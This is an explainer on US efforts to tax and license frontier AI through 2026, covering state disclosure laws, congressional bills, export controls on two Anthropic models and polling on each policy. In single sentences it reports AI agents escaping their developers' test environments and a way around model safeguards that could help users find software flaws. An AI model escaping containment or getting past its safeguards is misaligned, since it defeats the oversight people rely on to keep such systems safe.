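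| Washington, replacement servers | Legislature | State budget | Exemption ended |
| Washington, remaining exemption | Ferguson (D) | State budget | Proposed for the 2027–29 budget |
| Pennsylvania repeal of exemption | Both chambers | State budget | Passed by each chamber in June 2026; had not reached the governor by September |
| Maryland end of exemption | Moore (D) | State budget | Signaled September 2026 |
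| **Executive action** | | | |
| Share of AI chip sales to China | Trump (R) | Treasury | 15% agreed August 2025; 25% announced for the H200 in December 2025 |
| 25% tariff on some advanced chips | Trump (R) | Treasury | Took effect January 15, 2026 |
| **Abroad** | | | |
| European robot tax | Delvaux (Socialist) | Social security | Removed from the resolution adopted February 16, 2017 |
| South Korean cut in automation deduction | Government | National budget | Announced 2017 |

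## What has happened to proposals to license AI?

No American legislature has required AI developers to get permission before they train or release a powerful model. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, but California's passed only after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York weakened its law before it took effect. Congress hasn't passed even a disclosure law for frontier models. The nearest thing to a license came in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market without any new law.

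### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

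SB 1047 was a mandatory standard rather than a license. Each developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was reasonable, and the state could have sued developers that decided badly. An early version also required developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the agency and the perjury penalty in August 2024, shortly before both chambers passed the bill.

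Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and so would apply strict rules to even its most basic functions. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, Newsom considered the bill too broad and not properly based on risk.

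Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill much narrower than SB 1047. It was a disclosure law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It had no ban on risky releases and no shutdown requirement, and the final version no longer required audits. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

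Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 applies in full only to the largest developers, so it misses small, dangerous models about as badly as SB 1047 would have. The bills differ mainly in what they require companies to do.

State senators voted 37–0 for SB 53, according to the committee's analysis, but they did so before Wiener rewrote the bill, so the vote doesn't show unanimous support for disclosure. The deadline for the Senate's vote was in early June 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment reported in July that Wiener had just proposed the new transparency requirements.

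Newsom has since shown interest in stronger measures. On September 18, 2026, he signed an executive order to promote independent oversight and have officials explore an AI kill switch, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they passed the new text in 2026. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept some rules that are tougher than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and an office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

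The legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was "quietly stripped" during negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315. Technology lobbyists also fought that bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

| Bill | Ban on releasing risky models | Outside audits | Result |
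|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | Yes, according to NYU Stern | Rewritten before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten | No | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Takes effect January 2027 |

The Illinois audits check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. If a company promised to test once a year whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, it would pass by doing so, even if the danger justified monthly tests. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to securities law, under which a company must tell investors about its risks but the state doesn't judge whether its shares are a good buy.

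Apart from the audits, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism." CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also rely on published safety frameworks.

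Mandatory transparency also has some conservative support. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls it the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a specific safety test into a statute, but a weaker objection to a licensing agency, which could update its tests without waiting for the legislature.

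### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium so that states that ignored it would risk losing broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

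The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Cruz had negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she abandoned the deal, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he would lose. The moratorium also covered far more than frontier AI, and Blackburn was worried about its effect on laws that protect children and musicians. The vote therefore shows that almost no senator would publicly defend a broad moratorium, not that senators support licensing.

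House Republicans considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill late in 2025, but dropped the idea. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December, setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal funding from states whose rules conflicted with his policy. As Mills points out, the order made exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and states' own purchasing. An executive order can't override a state law on its own, so the task force would have to persuade judges.

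States kept proposing laws anyway. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills about AI, most of them unrelated to frontier safety. But in May, Colorado repealed its broad AI act and replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions.

### From licensing to testing in Congress

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring some AI companies to get a license in September 2023, four months after Altman asked for licensing at Blumenthal's hearing. Under their one-page framework, an independent agency would have licensed companies that develop general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, companies would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The two senators are not known to have turned the framework into a licensing bill.

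Another bipartisan group, led by Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, outlined a similar idea in April 2024. It listed licensing as one option for frontier models, but only to prevent biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. In December 2024 the group introduced a bill to create an office that would review frontier models for these dangers. The bill expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

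In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a less demanding bill than their earlier plan, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require federal testing but not approval, and leave licensing as an option for later.

A year later, the senators still had not gotten a vote. They asked congressional leaders for one in September 2026, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, Solender reported. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

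### The House bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft ran to nearly 270 pages and covered AI safety, worker training, cybersecurity and research. Its main safety rules would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and submit to audits, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The federal government would license the auditors, but not the models.

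Critics who wanted stricter regulation attacked the draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." She was worried about state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection, although the newspaper reported that the draft would leave the states' existing frontier AI laws in place. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

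Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the earlier draft without the workforce, cybersecurity and research sections. Trahan's announcement mentioned that an AI system had just escaped its developer's testing environment.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers. All would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time it is released. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, measured over three years, would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a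 licensed verification organization to assess them continuously.

A company must meet both conditions to enter a higher tier. One that spent $2 billion on AI research but earned only $40 million would therefore be exempt from the audits, even if its models were as dangerous as OpenAI's. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation, but no power to lower them appears in the summary.

The verification organization would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. No state law sets such a standard. But a poor assessment would not by itself stop a release. The organization would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and then within 72 hours.

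The secretary could then suspend the model, even if the company was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the first two orders could keep a model out of use for 135 days. To renew the suspension, the secretary would have to find again that the danger was imminent. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

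The FRONTIER Act therefore combines disclosure with a power to block. In return, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the summary, the ban is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The summary lists no three-year limit like the one in the June draft. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

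The changes won over some skeptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had doubts about the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date," according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

Other House members wrote narrower bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week. It would let Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns and require developers to keep the ability to carry them out, according to Lieu's office. In September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency test, before release, whether their most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological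 or radiological weapons. None of the House bills is known to have reached a floor vote.

Lieu has also privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Democrats have since won it. A committee could hold hearings on all of these bills, but it would not settle how much power a regulator should have.

### The Senate's talks and the proposed ban

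The federal proposal with the most powerful backers is a draft that senators have not published. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating it with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on the draft. The bill would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

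A power to block releases can be almost as strict as a license or much weaker. If every developer had to submit its model and wait for the government's tests, a release could depend on official approval even without a formal permit. Most models would reach the public without review if officials could act only after finding strong evidence of danger. The senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

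Thune controls the Senate floor and Cruz controls the Commerce Committee, so their participation matters more than another sponsor's would. But Cruz had already canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and no later vote is known. Democrats will take over the Senate in January, and the two Republicans will then lose control of the schedule.

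Sanders and Casar introduced the strictest proposal in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The pause comes close to the licensing that other legislators had given up on. The proposal has not received a vote either.

### Restricting models without a licensing law

While Congress negotiated, the Trump administration was also divided. In May 2026 some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug," according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Trump rejected one draft executive order as too regulatory and signed another on June 2. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, another LessWrong post, describes the two as nearly the same, except that the signed order would give the government 30 days instead of 90 to review a model before release.

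The final version, Executive Order 14409, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It called for developers to take part voluntarily and ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, explains that the order could not have created a license anyway, because Trump would have needed a new act of Congress or authority under an existing one, and the order did not invoke any such authority.

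The Commerce Department soon used an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States, which also counts as an export. Officials can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The act also exempts these decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies usually face.

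On June 12, the department sent such a letter about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write attacks. The letter covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

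A former State Department legal adviser described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026). The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 to control the export of some models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

On June 26 the government let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Fable 5 was back online the next day. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain while similar models remained available elsewhere.

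Also on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to customers vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration.

A company might treat a voluntary review as compulsory even if the government made no explicit threat. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. A 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $190 million, while a review that delayed the launch by five days would cost $50 million. A company that cared only about these two sums would agree to the review if it thought refusing carried more than about a one in four chance of such a shutdown.

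In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews, but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. He noted that the public didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the framework or whether companies could still share models with other governments. LawAI's similar verdict is independent support for Conner's, but the Center for American Progress's is not, because he works there.

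"De facto licensing" fairly describes how OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It fits Anthropic's case less well, because the government was blocking models already on sale, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, rather than deciding on applications. A proper license would also include published standards, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

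The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still use export controls for other reasons, and companies would probably argue in court about whether those were its real reasons.

### Why disclosure has done better

States have passed three disclosure laws, but both attempts to ban risky releases failed. In Congress, disclosure bills have stalled, as have the other proposals. No legislature is known to have voted on a true license for frontier models, and the main sponsors of licensing stopped asking for it before it came to a vote.

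Company lobbying explains a lot of what happened in the states. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and New York's bill became weaker in negotiations that included companies. Illinois, where the two best-known developers stayed out of the fight, is the one state that kept audits. But these are only three states, and other things had changed by 2026, when Illinois could copy two existing laws and models were more capable.

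Lobbying explains what happened in Congress less well, because most large AI companies want a light federal law that overrides state ones and have not got it. They seem to have been better at removing provisions from bills than at getting bills passed.

Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle to any federal law. He called the danger a hoax in September 2026, and he could veto a bill. But he was not president in 2023 and 2024, when the first licensing proposals failed. Joe Biden was more sympathetic to safety rules, but his 2023 executive order only required developers to report on large training runs, not to get a license. Trump also had no formal part in Newsom's veto. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic suggests that he objects more to laws that would bind him than to government control over models, though it may only show that his officials disagreed.

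Disputes over preemption help explain why even mild federal bills stall. Many Republicans and companies want a national law mainly because it would override state laws, while safety and consumer groups don't want to give up existing state laws for a federal one that might be weaker. More than 130 groups opposed the Great American AI Act, which was mostly about disclosure. The FRONTIER Act combines stronger federal powers with narrower preemption, and safety advocates received it more warmly. Preemption can't explain the outcomes in California and New York, because there are no local frontier AI laws for a state to override.

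Disclosure is also much easier to write into law. A legislature can order a company to publish its safety plan without deciding what a safe model is, and most leading developers were already publishing something similar. A licensing agency would have to decide which models need approval and what result counts as a pass. Even deciding which models need approval is difficult because, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out, developers can make a model more capable after training, using too little computing power to cross a legal threshold. This explanation fits the states, Congress and both presidents. It doesn't explain why New York dropped its audit requirement, since Illinois enacted one soon afterward.

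All these explanations are probably partly true, and the evidence is too limited to rank them precisely. Lobbying best explains why the state laws are as weak as they are. Preemption and Trump's opposition best explain why Congress has passed nothing since 2025. The lack of an agreed safety test makes licensing harder everywhere.

Proposals in Congress have recently become stricter again, however. From 2023 to 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley moved from licensing to testing, a weaker requirement. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments, legislators from both parties turned to a stricter measure, a power to block. For nervous legislators, this power has an advantage over licensing, because most companies would never have to wait for official approval and the government would act only when it could point to a danger.

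### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Like the tax bills, the federal bills below will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The table lists each measure's strictest power and last confirmed step.

| Measure | Backers | Strictest power | Last confirmed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | | | |
| California SB 1047 | Wiener (D) | Mandatory standards | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
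| California SB 53 | Wiener (D) | Disclosure | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bores (D) | Disclosure; mandatory standards before the rewrite | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Democratic legislature | Disclosure with audits | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
| **Congress** | | | |
| Licensing framework | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | License | One-page outline, September 2023 |
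| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Mandatory testing | Introduced September 2025; sponsors requested a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Disclosure with audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Power to block in emergencies | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Power to block in emergencies | Introduced July 2026 |
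| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Mandatory testing | Introduced September 18, 2026 |
| Unpublished Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Power to block | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban, plus a pause on other advanced AI | Introduced September 2026 |
| **Preemption** | | | |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | House Republicans, Cruz (R) | None over models | Senate removed it 99–1 on July 1, 2025 |
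| Executive Order 14365 | Trump (R) | None over models | Signed December 2025 |
| **Executive action on models** | | | |
| Executive Order 14409 | Trump (R) | Voluntary testing | Framework reportedly finished August 2026; still secret in October |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Power to block | Imposed June 12, 2026; lifted June 30 |

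## What do polls say about each?

Legislatures have shelved or weakened most proposals to tax or license AI, yet pollsters find majority support for many of them. No pollster is known to have asked Americans to choose between an AI tax and a safety license, and very few have described an actual license to them. Their tax questions are mostly about helping workers who lose their jobs, while their safety questions are mostly about testing and mandatory standards.

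### Taxes on AI companies

In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about taxing AI companies to pay for different programs. Support was 74 percent each for training displaced workers and creating jobs, 70 percent for expanding unemployment insurance and 59 percent for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The firm announced these results without a sample size or a breakdown by party. Still, the 15-point gap between job training and a universal basic income is too wide to be chance in a national poll of the usual size, so many voters evidently cared what the tax would pay for.

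Earmarking tax revenue may matter less in a real election than in a poll, since promising the revenue to green projects made only a small difference in Washington State's votes on carbon taxes.

People may also like a program more than the tax that would fund it. Working Families Power, an advocacy group that works with the Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of working-class voters in mid-2026. In that poll, 84 percent supported free training for displaced workers, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The least popular idea, with 69 percent support, was a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to an unemployment fund. Casar's tax, by contrast, falls mainly on companies that sell AI.

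The New Republic reported that the pollsters surveyed 2,511 registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. The results describe working-class voters, defined by income, education, type of work, home ownership and financial security, and don't represent all voters. A spokesman for the group said the agreement among respondents crossed party lines, but neither news report gives figures by party.

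Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more narrowly who should pay if the government funded a program to protect workers from AI. A tax on the companies that profit most from AI was preferred by 49 percent, and a tax on people worth more than $50 million by 27 percent. The other quarter answered "not sure." In the firm's March 2026 presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, Trump voters preferred the AI tax by 50 to 20 percent and Harris voters by 47 to 33. An AI tax may therefore be easier to sell to Republicans than the wealth tax Warren wants alongside it. But the question assumed that the program would exist, and people who wanted neither tax could only answer "not sure."

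The largest test of tax ideas also used Blue Rose's surveys. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops economic policies for AI, had 56,000 people evaluate 79 policies. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no "not sure" option. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents. The 12 most popular each had at least 70 percent support, a lead of at least 40 points.

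Job training and other workforce policies polled significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. CSAIP notes that taxes and public ownership were the least familiar ways to respond to AI, which may partly explain the gap. It also warns that a brief exchange of arguments can't predict how well support for a policy would hold up in a campaign.

Verasight, a survey company, paid for its own poll of 1,000 adults from June 3 to 8, 2026. It asked them to check which of seven ideas they would want state or federal policymakers to adopt, and they could check more than one. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular idea, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centers, with the revenue paid to all Americans as a dividend. Free retraining followed at 37.3 percent, easier access to unemployment benefits at 36.3 percent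 and an end to data center tax breaks at 35.9 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The list included no safety test or license. The only item that would restrict AI directly was a ban on using it, which 17.7 percent checked. Someone who wanted the government to test dangerous models but didn't want to ban AI had no option to check for that, so the dividend ranking first doesn't show that people prefer taxes to safety rules.

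In a separate June survey of 1,690 adults, Verasight found that 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, as Sanders's bill would. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) cautions that people tend to like redistribution more in the abstract than in detail. In July, the polling newsletter Opinion Today (2026) listed a CNBC poll under a headline about voters being "wary of government ownership" in companies. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a publicly owned fund sounds different from government ownership of companies, especially to people who distrust the current administration.

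### Regulation in general

Pollsters often ask whether the government should regulate AI more, without mentioning any particular rule. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a poll of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Annenberg recruits people at random, while many online pollsters rely on volunteers. In the poll, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent thought it had done too much. The share who thought it had done too little was 65 percent in February and March, but the increase could be chance. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people both times, and the average change in their individual answers was not statistically significant.

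Pollsters with different politics get similar results. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Rasmussen Reports, whose polls conservatives often cite, surveyed 1,074 likely voters in September. Its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that 64 percent thought the government needed to regulate AI and 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market.

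About two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, but this figure doesn't distinguish between people who want companies to publish a safety plan and people who want to outlaw superintelligence.

The partisan gap varies more between polls. Annenberg found 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5 found 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). Navigator found a smaller gap, with Democrats at 74 percent and Republicans at 61, and independents were lowest at 56.

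When pollsters instead describe a specific safety rule, the partisan gap nearly disappears. One likely reason is that Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress at the time of these polls. Republicans who think the government has done too little have to criticize their own party to say so, but they can support a safety test without doing that.

### Testing and mandatory standards

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger AI rules, has asked the most detailed questions about safety. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using online volunteers, and asked many of them to choose between two approaches. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21 percent. They preferred the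 ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent.

The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The table shows which form of oversight each question described.

| Question | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | Mandatory standards |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | Testing |
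| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | None in particular |
| Formal review, like new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | Close to a license |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | Review; no mention of refusal |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Review; no mention of refusal |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Standards |
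| Federal national security testing | 59% | 23% | Testing |

Standards got the most support when the alternative was least attractive, with no regulation and users bearing all the responsibility for illegal activity. Hardly anyone in Congress proposes that. The choice between a required and a voluntary review is much closer to what senators argue about, and support for requiring one was 13 points lower. The institute acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question.

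Among Democrats, 82 percent chose standards over no regulation, as did 77 percent of Republicans. The poll included only about 339 Republicans, so their results have a margin of error of roughly six points and the gap may not be real. Mandatory testing before release had 72 percent support in both parties. National security testing had the support of 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats, which suggests that a bill like Gottheimer and Lawler's might appeal to Republicans more than one focused on general safety.

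Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9 percent opposed it. The question presented a slowdown as a drawback, but many people would welcome one. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

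### Approval before release

The AI Policy Institute came closest to describing a real license in a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people for the news site Transformer. According to the site's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73 percent chose mandatory safety measures plus approval before deployment from a government board, which would certify that the company had dealt properly with extreme risks. Seven percent chose no regulation and 20 percent were unsure. Support was 74 percent among both Democrats and Republicans.

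That is strong support for something like a license, but the question also included mandatory standards. A person who liked the standards but not the board had to accept both or choose no regulation. The institute left the board out of its June 2026 question, and support was 78 percent. It isn't clear whether the extra five points came from dropping the approval requirement, from events in the 17 months between the polls or from chance.

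The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does more to inform people before asking their views. Respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides have reviewed. In its *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 81 percent of 3,610 registered voters wanted certain AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them. Seventy-four percent supported a new federal AI agency, including 68 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats.

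The program repeated the question about testing with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that so much caution would hurt innovation. But 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79 percent ultimately supported the test, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

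Republican support for the test rose from 76 to 84 percent between the surveys, while Democratic support fell from 88 to 81. Trump replaced Biden in that time, so some respondents may have been reacting to who would run the test. The changes are hard to interpret because the program surveyed registered voters in 2024 and all adults in 2025.

Both surveys are good evidence that people will accept a requirement for approval before use even after hearing the arguments against it. But they were about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, which would be tested for bias, legal violations and security flaws. A license for frontier models would cover different products and dangers.

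MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably increased support. The result also doesn't show support for licensing in particular, because an agency could enforce a disclosure law instead.

### The closest comparisons

In a July 2026 Data for Progress poll, 74 percent supported a tax that would pay for jobs programs, and 69 percent supported giving the government 30 days to review new AI models. The five-point difference is too small to show that the tax is more popular, especially since only 59 percent supported the tax when it would pay for a basic income. A 30-day review is also weaker than a license unless officials can block a model's release.

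The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the aims behind the two policies between September 24 and 28, 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Most Democrats and Republicans agreed about human control and workers, although Republicans cared more about growth and China.

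The public therefore seems to care about jobs and safety about equally. But people who want to protect workers may prefer a retraining program to a tax, and people who want to keep AI under control may prefer standards to a license.

Surveys of politicians don't fill the gap. Researchers asked 524 local elected officials about specific AI policies in spring 2022, and 504 in spring 2023. The second survey ended before Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework, and three years before Casar introduced his token tax. Many of the officials had also had little time to think about AI, since ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys.

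A proper comparison would describe a specific tax and a specific license to the same people, including the cost of each and the best argument against it. The pollster would randomize the order and let people choose both or neither.

### Why the results don't form a ranking

The table lists some of the results in order of support. For Blue Rose's question, the last column gives the answers of Harris and Trump voters instead of Democrats and Republicans.

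| Policy in the question | Instrument | Poll | Support | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | Mandatory standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% | Not given |
| Government test for AI that makes important decisions | Approval before use | Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 79% | 81% / 84% |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | Mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 78% | 82% / 77% |
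| Tax on AI companies for jobs programs | AI tax | Data for Progress, July 2026 | 74% | Not given |
| Safety measures plus a board's approval | License and standards | AI Policy Institute for Transformer, January 2025 | 73% | 74% / 74% |
| Tax on large companies that replace workers | Automation tax | Working Families Power, mid-2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Transfer of half of AI companies' stock | Tax in stock | Verasight survey in TNW, June 2026 | 69% | Not given |
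| 30-day government review of new models | Review | Data for Progress, July 2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Tax on AI companies for a basic income | AI tax | Data for Progress, July 2026 | 59% | Not given |
| AI tax rather than a wealth tax | AI tax | Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 49% | 47% / 50% |
| AI tax for a dividend, on a checklist | AI tax | Verasight, June 2026 | 39.9% | Not given |

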